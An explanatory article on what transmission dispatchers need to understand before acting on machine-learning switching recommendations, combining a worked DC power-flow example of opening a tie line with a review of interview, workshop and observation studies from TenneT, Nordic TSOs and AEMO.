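# What explanations transmission dispatchers want from machine-learning recommendations

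## What does a dispatcher decide, and where does a machine-learning recommendation come in?

Transmission dispatchers run the high-voltage electricity grid from control rooms. They monitor how much power each line and transformer carries, switch equipment in and out for maintenance, and step in when a flow comes too close to its limit. Much of the literature calls them operators. They work for transmission system operators (TSOs), the companies that run these grids, such as TenneT in the Netherlands and RTE in France. In recent years researchers, some of them at these companies, have built tools that propose actions to dispatchers, some of which use machine learning. A dispatcher who acts on a proposal is still responsible for the result. What dispatchers need to know before acting on a proposal depends on what their job involves.

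### The dispatcher's work and the N-1 rule

*Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making* (Koster, 2025), a master's thesis on TenneT's control rooms, describes monitoring as the core of every shift and the starting point for dispatchers' other work. Their routine tasks include checking schedules, coordinating maintenance crews, and carrying out planned switching. The most common unplanned problem is congestion, when a line or transformer carries more than its limit or would do so after a possible failure. Senior dispatchers usually take the harder congestion cases. Dispatchers also keep voltage and frequency within range and spend a good deal of time on the phone with power producers and regional grid companies. Koster's account of daily practice is based on close observation of only eight dispatchers in one TenneT control room, for the 150/110 kV grid, over two half-shifts, and on direct conversations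 with four of them.

Dispatchers must avoid overloads now and also keep the grid able to survive the next failure. A contingency is the possible sudden loss of a line, transformer or generator, and the N-1 rule requires the grid to stay within its limits after the loss of any single element. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1485* (2017) makes this rule law in the EU. Each TSO there keeps a list of contingencies, simulates them at least once every 15 minutes, and compares the simulated flows and voltages with the limits. In North America the interval is 30 minutes, according to NERC's *TOP-001-3 R13 and IRO-008-2 R4 Real-Time Assessments*, guidance from the continent's reliability regulator on an earlier version of its standard. Software does the calculations, but ReliabilityFirst's *Documenting Real time Assessment Internal Controls* (2020) stresses that the assessment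 is a human one, because a person has to judge the results.

The rule leaves room for that judgement. Under the European regulation, a TSO need not meet N-1 during a switching sequence, or while it prepares and carries out a remedy. It also need not meet N-1 where the consequences would stay local, unless the member state decides otherwise. After a contingency, a line may run above its permanent limit for a short time if the TSO has set a temporary limit and has a remedy ready to apply in time. The distinction between the "normal" and "alert" states also depends on remedies. A grid that would exceed its limits after some contingency still counts as normal if an available action would bring it back within them. Koster reports that dispatchers may let N-1 loading stand at 100 to 120% for a while, knowing that the wrong failure in that period could cause an overload. Sometimes they do nothing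 because they expect the weather or the electricity price to resolve the problem.

### Switching, redispatch and the power-flow study

Any step that removes or prevents a violation of a limit is a remedial action. Two kinds matter most for congestion.

A topological action changes how the grid is connected by opening or closing switches. Power divides among the available paths according to their impedance, so changing the paths changes the flow on nearby lines. A dispatcher might take a line out of service, or split one electrical node into two by opening a busbar coupler, the switch that joins two sections of a substation.

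Redispatch changes the output of power plants, typically lowering it on the side of the bottleneck that has too much power. It works, but the TSO has to pay the producers. *Identification of Technical Design Constraints and Considerations for Transmission Grid Expansion Planning* (2025) puts the cost of congestion in Germany at about 2.774 billion euros in 2024 and gives this as a reason TSOs look for alternatives. Redispatch can also be slow. In *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* (2020), Marot, Rozier and colleagues at RTE note that switching a line is quick, while starting up a plant can take a few hours. Koster writes that TenneT's dispatchers therefore try changing the grid's topology first and turn to redispatch when switching is not enough.

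Switching costs almost no money, but it wears equipment and moves the grid away from the layout that everyone in the control room knows. In *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning* (2026), a study with TenneT's participation, Groeneveld, Muñoz and colleagues optimise four quantities that they describe as real TSO decision criteria. One is the worst line loading under N-1. The other three measure how far and how often a plan departs from normal operation: topological depth (roughly, how many couplers are open), the number of switching actions, and the time the grid spends away from its reference layout. European law requires a TSO choosing among remedial actions to look for the most effective and economical one, and to weigh the risk that the switching itself causes a failure or a short circuit.

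To find out whether an action will work, dispatchers run a power-flow study, which calculates the flow on every line for a given set of generation, load and switch positions. To test a remedy, the dispatcher changes the switches in the model, runs the study, and reads the new flows. Rerunning the study with each contingency in turn shows whether the new layout also satisfies N-1. Marot and colleagues write that RTE's dispatchers mostly explore solutions by hand and validate the decision in their simulation tool. Koster found that TenneT's dispatchers also tested their own ideas about the state of the grid mainly by running studies.

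One event from those two half-shifts shows the order of work. A dispatcher saw the loading on a branch reach 110%. He held off acting and searched the network map for nearby equipment that might give relief. The forecast showed no congestion there. When the alarms came at 120%, he worked out two ways of rerouting the power, ran a study on each, and rejected both because neither relieved the branch enough. Redispatch would take too long, and forcing a plant to shut down was too risky. He then considered isolating a section of the grid. The study confirmed that this would clear the overload but sacrifice N-1 security. He accepted the trade-off and passed the switching sequence to a colleague to carry out. With this temporary fix in place, he ordered redispatch from one producer, saw that the expected relief fell short of the 50 MW he needed, and ordered more from another. While waiting, he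 traced the overload to a facility that had declared an output of 0 MW but was producing 70 MW.

### Where a recommender enters

In that event the computers displayed measurements and ran calculations, and the dispatcher thought of every candidate action himself. A recommender takes over part of that last step by using machine learning or optimisation to propose remedial actions. It is used after the problem has appeared, in the measurements or in a forecast, and before the dispatcher has settled on a remedy. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025), whose co-authors include staff of TenneT and RTE, says that people handling congested lines have limited access to automated decision support and rely on manual exploration and experience.

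Software can help because there are too many possible actions for a dispatcher to search. Nine substations with ten possible layouts each would give a billion combinations, without counting the choice of when to switch. A dispatcher tries the few that experience suggests. A machine-learning model can train on large numbers of simulated grid states until it predicts which actions tend to relieve which overloads, narrowing the billion to a handful that a conventional simulator can check. Other recommenders find their handful by optimisation, with little or no learning. The dispatcher may hardly notice the difference, since in both cases somebody else's method has chosen the proposal.

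A tool can propose switching actions the day before or in real time. TenneT checks the security of the next day's grid on the evening before, and the GridOptions tool, which Viebahn, Kop and colleagues describe from the developers' perspective in *GridOptions Tool*, offers its switching plans at that stage. *Power Grid Congestion Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero* (2022) presents a demonstration assistant intended for real-time use. It adapts AlphaZero, a method best known for mastering chess and Go, and produces recommendations in under a second. The assistant lists several switching actions with the probable outcome of each, and the dispatcher evaluates them and makes the final decision. Showing each action with its expected result reflects what the developers assumed a dispatcher would want, which is weaker evidence than a dispatcher's own request.

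Viebahn and colleagues point out that dispatchers are used to software that finds problems but won't necessarily trust software that also offers solutions. Recommendations themselves are not new, though. The European regulation set up regional security coordinators, which look across several countries' grids and recommend remedial actions to the TSOs. Each TSO decides whether to follow the advice and stays responsible for the security of its own area. The coordinators report every year how many recommendations the TSOs refused, and why. The North American rules also put the duty to act on the grid company. Under NERC's *Transmission Operations*, a transmission operator maintains reliability through its own actions or by issuing instructions to others.

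Explaining a machine-learning model usually means accounting for an output, such as why the model labelled a photograph a dog or gave a loan applicant a low score. A control-room recommendation is also a proposed action on a physical system, and the dispatcher who receives it already understands that system. Koster reports that many of TenneT's dispatchers worked at substations before they came to the control room. Marot and colleagues write that RTE's dispatchers have deep knowledge of the equipment and electrical behaviour of their own area, and that learning a different area can take months. A dispatcher with that knowledge can have a firm opinion on a proposed switching action without knowing anything about the model behind it. Westerbeck, Merz and colleagues (2026), in *Constraints for real world transmission topology optimization in transmission grids*, drew on this knowledge when they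 showed dispatchers topologies and asked, "would you switch this topology, and if not why?"

A proposal such as "open this switch" needs one explanation of why the model chose it, based on the model's training and inputs, and another of why it would be right for the grid, based on flows and limits. A power-flow study can provide much of the second explanation even when the model's workings are hidden. But the study tests only the action that someone enters, so it doesn't show whether an untried action would be better. It also takes the assumed generation and load as given, and in the TenneT event one facility's declared output was wrong by 70 MW.

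### A worked grid

In a small invented grid, plant A feeds two substations, B with a load of 160 MW and C with a load of 480 MW. Two equal circuits run from A to B, two run from A to C, and a single circuit, the tie, joins B and C. Every circuit has the same reactance, the property that governs how power divides between them.

The linear or "DC" approximation is enough to solve it. It ignores losses and assumes equal voltage everywhere, so that the flow on a circuit is simply the difference in voltage angle between its ends divided by its reactance. TSOs use it for quick screening and repeat the important cases with the full AC equations. Write $d_B$ for the angle difference between A and B and $d_C$ for that between A and C, in units chosen so that a difference of 1 drives 1 MW through one circuit. Each A–B circuit then carries $d_B$, each A–C circuit carries $d_C$, and the tie carries $d_C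 - d_B$ from B to C. What arrives at each substation, less what leaves it, must equal its load:

$$2d_B - (d_C - d_B) = 160$$

$$2d_C + (d_C - d_B) = 480$$

The solution is $d_B = 120$ and $d_C = 200$, so the tie carries 80 MW. Every circuit is comfortably within its limit.

If one A–B circuit trips, the term $2d_B$ in the equation for B becomes $d_B$, and the solution changes to $d_B = 192$ and $d_C = 224$.

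| Connection | Limit per circuit | Normal flow per circuit | After losing one A–B circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A–B (two circuits) | 180 MW | 120 MW (67%) | 192 MW on the one left (107%) |
| A–C (two circuits) | 500 MW | 200 MW (40%) | 224 MW (45%) |
| B–C (the tie) | 200 MW | 80 MW (40%) | 32 MW (16%) |

The surviving A–B circuit would carry 192 MW, above its 180 MW limit. That is an N-1 violation, although nothing is overloaded now. The example gives each circuit a single limit and leaves out the brief overloads that the European rules can permit. Losing any other circuit would not overload anything. If one A–C circuit trips, its twin carries 320 MW, 64% of its limit, while the A–B circuits rise to 89% and the tie to 80%. If the tie trips, no circuit goes above half its limit.

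The arithmetic also shows why dispatchers run studies even on grids they know well. Only 72 MW of the 120 MW on the lost circuit moves to its twin. The A–C circuits pick up the other 48 MW between them, and the flow over the tie from B to C drops by the same amount. A person can follow this on paper with three substations, but a real control area has far more lines, and the flow on each shifts a little when any other one trips.

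A recommender examines this grid and proposes a single action: open the tie between B and C. On its face the advice is odd, since it takes a healthy circuit out of a grid whose trouble is a shortage of capacity. Before switching, a dispatcher could ask five things about it:

1. Which contingency is opening the tie meant to guard against?
2. Does the reason for opening it agree with the way power divides between the circuits, and with the way dispatchers run this part of the grid?
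3. What else would bring the 192 MW below 180, and why did the recommender not propose that?
4. How sure is the recommender, and is it sure of the forecast loads, of the calculated flows or of its choice of action?
5. What will each circuit carry once the tie is open, both straight away and after the next loss?

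## What have dispatchers been asked about explanations, and how strong is the evidence?

A dispatcher could reasonably ask all five questions about the tie, but it is harder to establish whether dispatchers in real control rooms do ask them and which ones they care about most. Researchers have interviewed dispatchers about their tools, surveyed their attitudes to automation, run workshops on future control rooms and observed dispatchers during shifts, but these studies seldom focused on explanations. Much of the evidence therefore comes from remarks dispatchers made while discussing other subjects, and from how they check decisions that were not proposed by a machine.

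Evidence about explanations can come from what dispatchers say they want, what they do, or what developers assume they want, and each can mislead. Dispatchers sometimes ask for features in a workshop and then ignore them on shift. A dispatcher who runs a power-flow study before switching cares about the flows, but may not accept a recommender's figures in place of the study. Developers often know both the grid and the tool well, so their assumptions may be good, but they are untested until a dispatcher works with the result.

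### What dispatchers have said

Svensson's licentiate thesis, *Being in Control* (Chalmers University of Technology, Sweden, 2025), reports the views of people who work in or near Nordic control rooms. She first interviewed 18 people online for about an hour each, finding them through existing contacts and their contacts. They came from transmission, hydropower and nuclear power, and only half had ever worked as operators. The others included specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with technology.

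Svensson then sent a 20-question questionnaire to the Nordic TSOs, and 15 people answered. Some switch lines, some balance production against consumption, some calculate transfer limits and some run the whole shift, so not all of them choose remedial actions. The response rate is unknown because a contact person at each company passed the questionnaire on, some contacts never replied, and the TSOs keep the size of their control-room staff confidential.

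The questionnaire covered how people's tasks had changed over five years, how they expected and wanted those tasks to change, and what they thought of their tools and of more automation. Svensson mentions no question about what a tool should explain. The answers relate to explanation only indirectly, and most of the complaints are about reliability.

Nine of the 15 respondents were dissatisfied with their current tools and four were satisfied. Nine were optimistic about more automated tools, and twelve thought such tools would make their work more efficient. An engineer in charge of a shift described the frustration when complicated systems "spit out the wrong answers" or stop working just when people rely on them, and expected more reliable tools to gain more acceptance. Another respondent, who works on balancing, spent much of the day checking forecasts of production and consumption. If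 that person doubted a recommendation, the reason might well be its input data.

A power system analyst wrote, "We double-check everything", and wished instead to "calculate and model once and trust the processes". This gives reason to doubt that more explanation is always welcome. An explanation would add to this analyst's work if it gave more figures to verify, and would reduce it only if it contained what the analyst would otherwise have looked up. We can't tell from the remark which would happen, because it concerns routine calculations and checks rather than a recommended action.

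The engineer who complained of wrong answers also said that automation would demand new skills, namely bug fixing and "learning exactly how the algorithms work to identify problems", and doubted that operators want to learn them. Of the answers Svensson quotes, this is the closest to an opinion on explaining the model itself, and it is unfavourable. But both interviewees and questionnaire respondents told her that when automation goes wrong, the person in charge has to know what it was trying to do. The two views are compatible if people want to know the tool's purpose, such as relieving a particular line after a particular loss, but have little interest in its method. Svensson reports no question that would test this interpretation.

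Her interviewees from all three industries agreed that foreseeing the consequences of a decision is one of an operator's main responsibilities. This supports the idea that a dispatcher will want to see the flows an action would produce, although the interviewees were describing their job, not a recommender.

Her discussion of feedback mixes the interviews with theory. She writes that operators must understand why automation behaves as it does, and warns that its signals may be missing, ambiguous or too easy to overlook. She takes this warning from an engineering psychology textbook and quotes no interviewee alongside it. She names transparency and trust as subjects for later research.

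Svensson finds the questionnaire answers remarkably consistent and takes that as a sign of their validity. The answers were consistent about the need for automation, and all 15 respondents expected it to spread, but they were divided on whether the present tools help people do their jobs: six said yes, six said no and three took neither side. With 15 volunteers from an unknown number of recipients, the questionnaire can show that an opinion exists among Nordic control-room staff, but not how common it is.

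*Control Room of the Future* (Goodwin, Vered and colleagues, 2026) reports what control-room staff in Australia said they would like to have. The researchers, from Monash University, did the work for CSIRO, the national science agency, together with the Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO). AEMO runs the power system and electricity market in the eastern and southern states, while separate companies own the lines and substations. Its control-room staff respond to contingencies, as transmission dispatchers do elsewhere, but also manage reserves and the market.

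Ten AEMO operators, managers and trainers joined a two-and-a-half-hour online workshop in August 2025. Each wrote digital notes on what they would like to know, do and see in a future control room, 62 in all. They then wrote 30 more on what might stand in the way, and drew storyboards in four groups. The researchers sorted the ideas into 14 themes, including contingency analysis and AI suggestions for what to do next. Participants were interested in AI help with shift handovers, filtering alarms and finding the right procedure, but wanted humans to stay in charge.

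In October 2025 members of the team ran a similar workshop with about 60 people at a conference of Australian control-room organisations. Some of them also wanted routine work automated and actions recommended to them. The participants came from gas, water, and fire and rescue services as well as electricity, so the workshop is weak evidence about transmission in particular.

Goodwin and colleagues describe no session in which anyone saw an AI recommendation. Their participants were imagining one, and they wanted the recommendation itself rather than an explanation of it. Westerbeck and colleagues asked dispatchers to judge actual topologies, which is closer to the question. The dispatchers gave reasons for refusing an action. Developers can use these reasons to work out what an explanation would have to address, but a dispatcher can give them without having any view on explanations.

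### What researchers saw dispatchers do

Goodwin and colleagues also observed two AEMO employees, an operator with about two years' experience and a specialist with five, during one training day. Both wore glasses that recorded where they looked. They worked together through three simulated scenarios of about an hour each: ordinary duties, a shortage of reserves in New South Wales, and sudden events on the network. Cameras filmed the desks while six researchers took notes. The eye-tracking software often confused the overlapping windows on the seven screens, so the team had to correct its output by hand and fully processed only three of the six recordings.

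One of the events was an alarm for a line that had tripped. The specialist spent two and a half minutes investigating it and in that time used ten windows belonging to four applications, changing between applications or windows fourteen times. The search began with the list of alarms and went on to the single-line diagram, a schematic map of the network, and then to displays of the market and of live measurements. A longer task, which combined an alarm with changes to constraints, took six and a half minutes and drew in five further windows. (Constraints here are the limits that AEMO sets on flows and generation when it runs the market.)

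The order of the search suggests that a person facing an alarm first establishes what has failed, then where it is in the network, and then what it affects. A recommender that presented these facts first might save some searching. But eye tracking records only where people look, so their reasons have to be inferred, and the two participants looked at different things during the same two and a half minutes. The operator kept several small alarm windows open. The specialist had one large alarm window, opened several close-up views of the network diagram and made heavy use of a summary of the regional market. Because the two had divided the work, the researchers could not tell how much of the difference came from habit and how much from the task.

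The operator and the specialist also worked with an older kind of recommendation, AEMO's written procedures, which set out what to do in given circumstances. The researchers saw staff open these documents by hand, cross-check the steps, find the recommended action, and confirm that it applied to the situation. One procedure, for an automatic scheme that cuts load or generation after a contingency, runs to about 170 pages. Staff made these checks even though they trusted the procedures. They would presumably check a recommender's advice at least as closely, and that advice would lack the standing of an approved procedure.

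At one point, the two participants spent about three minutes at a single desk, assessing a situation together while looking at the procedures and constraint screens. The researchers saw similar collaboration in AEMO's live control room, where staff pointed at each other's screens and briefed one another aloud. At the change of shift, incoming staff pieced the situation together from spoken summaries and their colleagues' private notes. A dispatcher who accepts a recommendation may therefore have to justify it to a colleague within minutes and to the next shift hours later, so an explanation that only that dispatcher can follow would be of limited use.

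These observations come from conditions that differ from ordinary work. The researchers chose training because it is more stressful and involves more use of applications per hour than most shifts. The researchers turned off the shared wall screen, and the simulator lacked live weather displays. They spent only one day in the live control room, where confidentiality limited them to notes and sketches.

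Koster observed live work on a transmission grid at TenneT, which makes this evidence more directly relevant, but saw only a few events closely in two half-shifts. In the event described earlier, the dispatcher supported his decision with power-flow studies. He checked a predicted result before acting, compared options, and knew which protection he was giving up.

His behaviour doesn't show how he would treat a tool that had already run those studies. He might act on its results, or he might run the studies again because he trusts simulations he runs himself. If dispatchers would rerun the studies, a display of predicted flows would help them choose what to test but save them little work. To find out, a developer has to watch dispatchers use a working recommender.

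All three studies found that dispatchers work across many separate tools. Koster describes TenneT's dispatchers moving between fragmented systems to find out why real conditions differ from the forecast. Goodwin and colleagues counted 28 applications in AEMO's training scenarios, of which staff used ten to twelve heavily. Svensson's respondents complained of too many support tools, and one objected that new ones are added without any thought for how they work together. The evidence for this problem is much stronger than for any finding about explanations, because it comes from different countries and methods. An explanation that opens in another window adds to the problem.

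### What developers and researchers assume

In one recommendation, Goodwin and colleagues write that the operator must have "short, human-readable detail of why that suggestion or guidance is being provided" wherever a control room uses AI. They cite the conference workshop and a note from the AEMO workshop, which reads "have automatic suggestions to resolve alarms". The note does not mention reasons. The researchers, whose team includes specialists in explainable AI, added the requirement for an explanation themselves.

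Three or four AEMO staff later went through the researchers' recommendations in two sessions and scored each from one to five for priority and for feasibility. They gave explainable AI guidance mid-to-high priority and middling feasibility. They gave high priority to two uses of it, grouping related alarms and searching the procedures, and to a separate proposal to open the right procedure automatically, at the right step, when an operator investigates an alarm. These few people thought explainable AI was worth pursuing, but they were rating whole projects, so their scores don't show which explanations they would prefer to read.

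Goodwin and colleagues give more specific advice in their 25 guidelines for control-room displays, the last four of which concern explaining AI. They recommend showing the reasoning visually, for example with bars for the importance of each input or with confidence indicators, stating a prediction's uncertainty openly, fitting the technical detail to the reader, and giving a summary first with more detail on request. For each, they cite the general literature on explainable AI and on how people explain things to one another. The four recommendations may be sound, but the support for them comes from outside the control room, and the researchers say that explainable interfaces still need exploring and testing.

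Elsewhere they are less cautious and describe their results as valid for control rooms outside Australia and the energy sector. The Dutch and Nordic evidence supports this for the clutter of applications, but there is no comparable evidence for the guidelines on explaining AI.

TenneT's plans rest on similar assumptions. Koster starts from "hypervision", a concept shared by several TSOs in which a single AI-supported interface brings together the dispatcher's scattered tools and recommends courses of action. Its guiding principle, which Koster credits to RTE and to Leyli-abadi and colleagues, is to provide "the right information to the right person at the right time". This principle doesn't specify what the right information is, and Koster points out that the concept does not yet define how the dispatcher and the AI should interact. Koster also places the thesis alongside AI4REALNET, a European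 collaboration on AI for real-world network operations.

Koster argues that GridOptions and similar tools give dispatchers context and recommendations but no way to respond. In Koster's view, good decisions under uncertainty need an exchange in which the tool also learns from its user. If that is right, the most useful explanation might be the answer to a dispatcher's follow-up question, which a fixed display can't give. Koster draws on theories of human–machine teamwork as well as visits to the control room, so the argument partly reflects a designer's view.

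Who did the research also matters. Koster's mentor at TenneT was Jan Viebahn, first author of the paper on GridOptions, and the thesis aimed to improve how dispatchers and AI work together, using GridOptions as its example. It did not examine whether dispatchers want such a partner. Koster's conclusions about what dispatchers need from the tool therefore call for more care, but this is no reason to doubt the account of a dispatcher running power-flow studies, which would look the same whatever Koster thought of AI. AEMO's staff were likewise partners in the Australian project as well as its subjects. One of Svensson's respondents, who expected future systems to propose suitable actions, saw the opposite problem as the usual one, writing that "the actual users have little to say about the final product".

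### Where the five questions come from

Sorted by kind of evidence, the support for each of the five questions looks like this.

| Question about a recommendation | What dispatchers and colleagues said | What researchers saw | What developers and researchers assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which contingency does it address? | Goodwin and colleagues found contingency analysis among the themes of AEMO's workshop | Koster saw a dispatcher weigh a remedy against the loss of N-1 security | Goodwin and colleagues suggest marking contingency violations on the network diagram |
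| Does the reasoning fit the physics and operating practice? | Svensson heard that staff must know what misbehaving automation was attempting | Goodwin and colleagues saw staff check whether a written procedure fitted the situation | Goodwin and colleagues want a procedure search to show why it chose its results |
| What are the alternatives? | Nothing direct | Koster saw a dispatcher test and reject two reroutings before settling on a third option | The AlphaZero assistant lists several actions |
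| How sure is the system? | Svensson's respondents complained of wrong answers and of time spent checking forecasts | Koster saw a dispatcher trace an overload to a false declaration of output | Goodwin and colleagues advise showing confidence levels and uncertainty ranges |
| What will the flows be afterwards? | Svensson's interviewees called foreseeing consequences a main responsibility | Koster saw dispatchers test their ideas with power-flow studies | The AlphaZero assistant shows the probable outcome of each action |

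The middle column has the strongest support. Dispatchers check the predicted flows and compare options when they work alone, and they would probably still care about both when a machine makes the proposal. The column of statements is weaker than it looks because nearly all of it comes from people talking about their work in general, some of whom were not dispatchers.

Dispatchers who complain about wrong answers may simply want fewer of them, and a percentage beside each answer might not reassure them. Designers inferred the need for a confidence indicator from such complaints. In the TenneT event, the problem was a false input, which a recommender could also have accepted.

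The five questions therefore come from several sources, and their order is not a ranking. Neither Goodwin and colleagues nor Svensson describes asking anyone to compare kinds of explanation, so a developer with room on the screen for only two items can't learn from these studies which two to show. The list may also be incomplete. AEMO's staff spent a good deal of effort finding the procedure that applied, and a dispatcher might value a reference to that procedure more than an answer to any of the five questions. At TenneT the dispatcher ordered redispatch from two producers in turn, so how long a remedy takes and whom to call could matter as much as how well it works.

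A direct test would give dispatchers the same proposals with different explanations. For the proposal to open the tie, some would see bars showing how much each load and plant output influenced the model, and others would see the flow on every circuit before and after the loss of an A–B circuit. The test would need both good and bad proposals, because an explanation that dispatchers like may also persuade them to accept a mistake. Researchers would record which proposals each dispatcher accepted, how long each decision took, which studies the dispatcher still ran, and, separately, which explanation the dispatcher preferred.

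## Which contingency does the action address, and what will the flows be afterwards?

Before any failure, a dispatcher looking at the worked grid would see no reason to open the tie, since the grid's busiest circuits, the two from A to B, are at 67% of their limit. The reason to open it is that losing one of those circuits would overload the other if the tie were closed, but not if it were open. If the recommender names this contingency, the dispatcher can check the claim against the flows after the switch.

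On a real grid, the name of the contingency and the predicted flows are each of little use without the other. *Transmission Topology Optimization using accelerated MapElites* (Westerbeck, Hilfrich and Witthaut, 2026) tests a recommender called ToOp on two European grids. The larger has 1,526 branches (lines and transformers) and a list of 752 contingencies, so the flow on every branch after every contingency comes to more than a million numbers, and a before-and-after comparison doubles that. Knowing which contingency the action addresses lets a dispatcher find the few flows that matter, but the dispatcher still needs those flows to check that the action helps.

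### How much of a lost circuit's flow lands on its neighbour

When one A–B circuit trips, the flow on its twin rises from 120 to 192 MW. The equations for the whole grid give that answer, but there is a shorter way to it, which recommenders use to screen large numbers of cases. It relies on the line outage distribution factor, the share of a lost line's flow that moves onto another particular line. Flores, Sang and McGarry (2026), in *Line Outage Impact Factor (LOIF)*, define it as the change in flow on the surviving line $a$ divided by the flow that the lost line $b$ carried beforehand:

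$$L_{a,b} = \frac{\Delta P_a}{P_b^{\text{pre}}}$$

For the A–B pair this is 72 divided by 120, or 0.6. We can also get the factor without first solving for the 72 MW, by working out how one extra megawatt sent from A to B would divide between the direct circuits and the route through C. If each circuit has a reactance of 1, the route through C has a reactance of 3/2, because the two parallel A–C circuits contribute 1/2 and the tie contributes 1. Power divides in inverse proportion to reactance, so the route through C carries two-thirds as much as each direct circuit. The extra megawatt therefore splits into 0.375 MW on each of the two direct circuits and 0.25 MW through C.

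The remaining step is a trick that *Non-Local Impact of Link Failures in Linear Flow Networks* (2018) sets out. Leave the failed circuit in the model, feed in at its A end exactly as much power as it carries, and take the same amount out at its B end. The circuit now exchanges nothing with the rest of the grid, just as if it had tripped. Call the amount $f$. Feeding it in also raises the flow on the circuit itself, so $f$ has to equal the original 120 MW plus 0.375 of $f$:

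$$f = 120 + 0.375f \quad\Rightarrow\quad f = \frac{120}{1-0.375} = 192$$

The twin picks up 0.375 of those 192 MW, which is 72 MW. As a share of the 120 MW lost, that is

$$L = \frac{0.375}{1-0.375} = 0.6, \qquad 120 + 0.6 \times 120 = 192 \text{ MW}$$

The general formula has the same form. Its numerator is the share of a transfer between the lost line's two ends that would flow over the surviving line, and its denominator is one minus the share that would flow over the lost line. Each A–C circuit has a factor of 0.2. The tie's factor is −0.4, which is negative because the tie carries 48 MW less from B to C after the loss.

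In the DC approximation, the 0.6 depends only on the reactances and on which circuits are in service, so a dispatcher can use it as a rule at any time of day. If one A–B circuit trips, the other will carry 1.6 times what each carries now. With a limit of 180 MW, the pair therefore fails N-1 whenever each circuit carries more than 112.5 MW. That is 62.5% of the limit, which would look normal on an ordinary loading display.

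A factor can still mislead a reader who forgets how much the lost line was carrying. Flores and colleagues point out that losing a heavily used line can matter a good deal even where the factor is low. They propose measuring the change in flow relative to what the surviving line carried before, which in the worked grid is +60% for the twin, +12% for each A–C circuit and −60% for the tie. They designed this measure for choosing where to install measuring devices, where a large drop is as informative as a large rise. A dispatcher choosing a remedy has to compare the change with the limit. The 72 MW added to the twin matters because the twin has room for only 60 MW.

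### Opening the tie, before and after

Opening the tie changes the factors as well as the flows. Power can then reach B only over the A–B pair and C only over the A–C pair, so when one circuit of a pair trips, all of its flow moves to the other. The factor for the A–B pair therefore rises from 0.6 to 1, but the action still works because the circuits start from a lower flow. With the tie closed, the A–B circuits also carry 80 MW of C's power, which travels through B. With the tie open, they supply only B, at 80 MW each, and if one trips, the other carries 160 MW.

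The A–C pair also has a factor of 1 now, but its circuits carry 240 MW each, so the same factor moves three times as much power. The table gives the flow on each circuit still in service and its loading as a share of the limit.

| Situation | A–B circuit, tie closed | A–B circuit, tie open | A–C circuit, tie closed | A–C circuit, tie open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing lost | 120 MW (67%) | 80 MW (44%) | 200 MW (40%) | 240 MW (48%) |
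| One A–B circuit lost | 192 MW (107%) | 160 MW (89%) | 224 MW (45%) | 240 MW (48%) |
| One A–C circuit lost | 160 MW (89%) | 80 MW (44%) | 320 MW (64%) | 480 MW (96%) |
| Both A–B circuits lost | none left | none left, B has no supply | 320 MW (64%) | 240 MW (48%) |

A recommender might give its reason as "relieves A–B". The table supports this in every row where an A–B circuit is still running, but a dispatcher who read only that reason would miss two things.

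One is the A–C pair, where losing one circuit would now leave the other with 20 MW to spare, down from 180 MW before the action. If C's load turned out about 4% higher than forecast, the action would have replaced one N-1 violation with another. Westerbeck and colleagues drew constraints from dispatchers' reasons for refusing a topology, and one is that limiting the current on a branch must not create new congestion.

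Opening the tie also removes B's back-up. With the tie closed, the grid could lose both A–B circuits and still supply B through C, with 160 MW on a tie rated for 200 MW. With the tie open, the same double loss blacks out B. The tie never gave C the same protection, because if both A–C circuits failed it would have to carry 480 MW, more than twice its limit. Neither the one-line reason nor an ordinary N-1 result would show the dispatcher that B loses this protection.

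A summary figure can leave out as much as a short sentence. In the worked grid, the action lowers the highest post-contingency loading from 107% to 96%. Groeneveld and colleagues include a worst-case figure of this kind among the four quantities they optimise. But the 107% is the loading on an A–B circuit after its twin trips, while the 96% is on an A–C circuit after a different contingency. Loading on the A–B circuit, which the action was meant to help, falls from 107% to 89%. The single figure therefore understates the relief and doesn't show that the highest loading is now on a different circuit.

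An optimiser's own score can show even less of how the flows change. ToOp takes the highest post-contingency flow on each branch and adds up the amounts above the branch limits. In the worked example, the total is 24 MW with the tie closed, 12 MW on each A–B circuit, and zero with it open. The total doesn't include the rise on the A–C pair from 64% to 96%, because both values are below the limit. The score is a reasonable way to search large numbers of topologies, and ToOp separately counts how far each one departs from the normal layout. But as an explanation for a dispatcher, "overload reduced from 24 MW to zero" would omit the rise on A–C, just as "relieves A–B" does.

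### Which losses the result covers

When a recommender reports that a grid is N-1 secure, the result covers only the contingencies on its list. ToOp's list contains single lines, generators and some events that remove several elements at once, such as the failure of a pylon. If the two A–B circuits hang on the same pylons, one such event would remove both. ToOp discards any switching action that would cut off part of the grid under a contingency on its list, so in that case it would never propose opening the tie. A recommender whose list left out the pylon failure could propose it and still report the grid as N-1 secure.

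TSOs also differ in how they treat failures of busbars, the conductors inside a substation to which the circuits connect. When a busbar fails, everything attached to it goes out of service. At one of the two TSOs now trying ToOp, the staff who plan the next day's operation require that a proposed topology not make the consequences of a busbar failure worse than they already were. The analysis for the other TSO's grid currently leaves out busbar failures. TenneT's requirements for GridOptions, which Viebahn and colleagues set out in their paper on the tool's design, include busbar failures even at lower voltages, where load or generation is lost along with the busbar. These requirements cover which contingencies the software tests, but give much less detail on how it should report them to a dispatcher. A dispatcher who reads "N-1 secure" would need to know at least whether the software tested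 busbar and pylon failures.

The predicted flows also depend on how they are calculated. The figures in the table come from the DC approximation. According to van Dijk, Westerbeck and colleagues (2024), in *Unified algebraic deviation of distribution factors in linear power flow*, it is applicable when voltages are close to their set point and losses and loading are not too high. Congested grids are heavily loaded, so the approximation is least reliable when dispatchers need remedies, and a DC result of 96% is not enough to justify switching. ToOp uses the approximation to search, then runs a full AC contingency analysis on each surviving candidate before anyone sees it. To save time, it starts with the 20 contingencies that looked worst in the DC run and drops the candidate if the results are bad. The analysis leaves out short-circuit currents and dynamic stability, which ToOp's developers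 rely on planners to study where necessary.

GridOptions searches in the same approximate way, but TenneT required that the load-flow results on the dispatcher's screen come from the simulator it already uses in operations. Dispatchers who distrust the tool's calculations should then have no reason to rerun the studies behind a recommendation, but those who distrust studies they didn't set up themselves still would.

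### What three dispatchers checked in GridOptions

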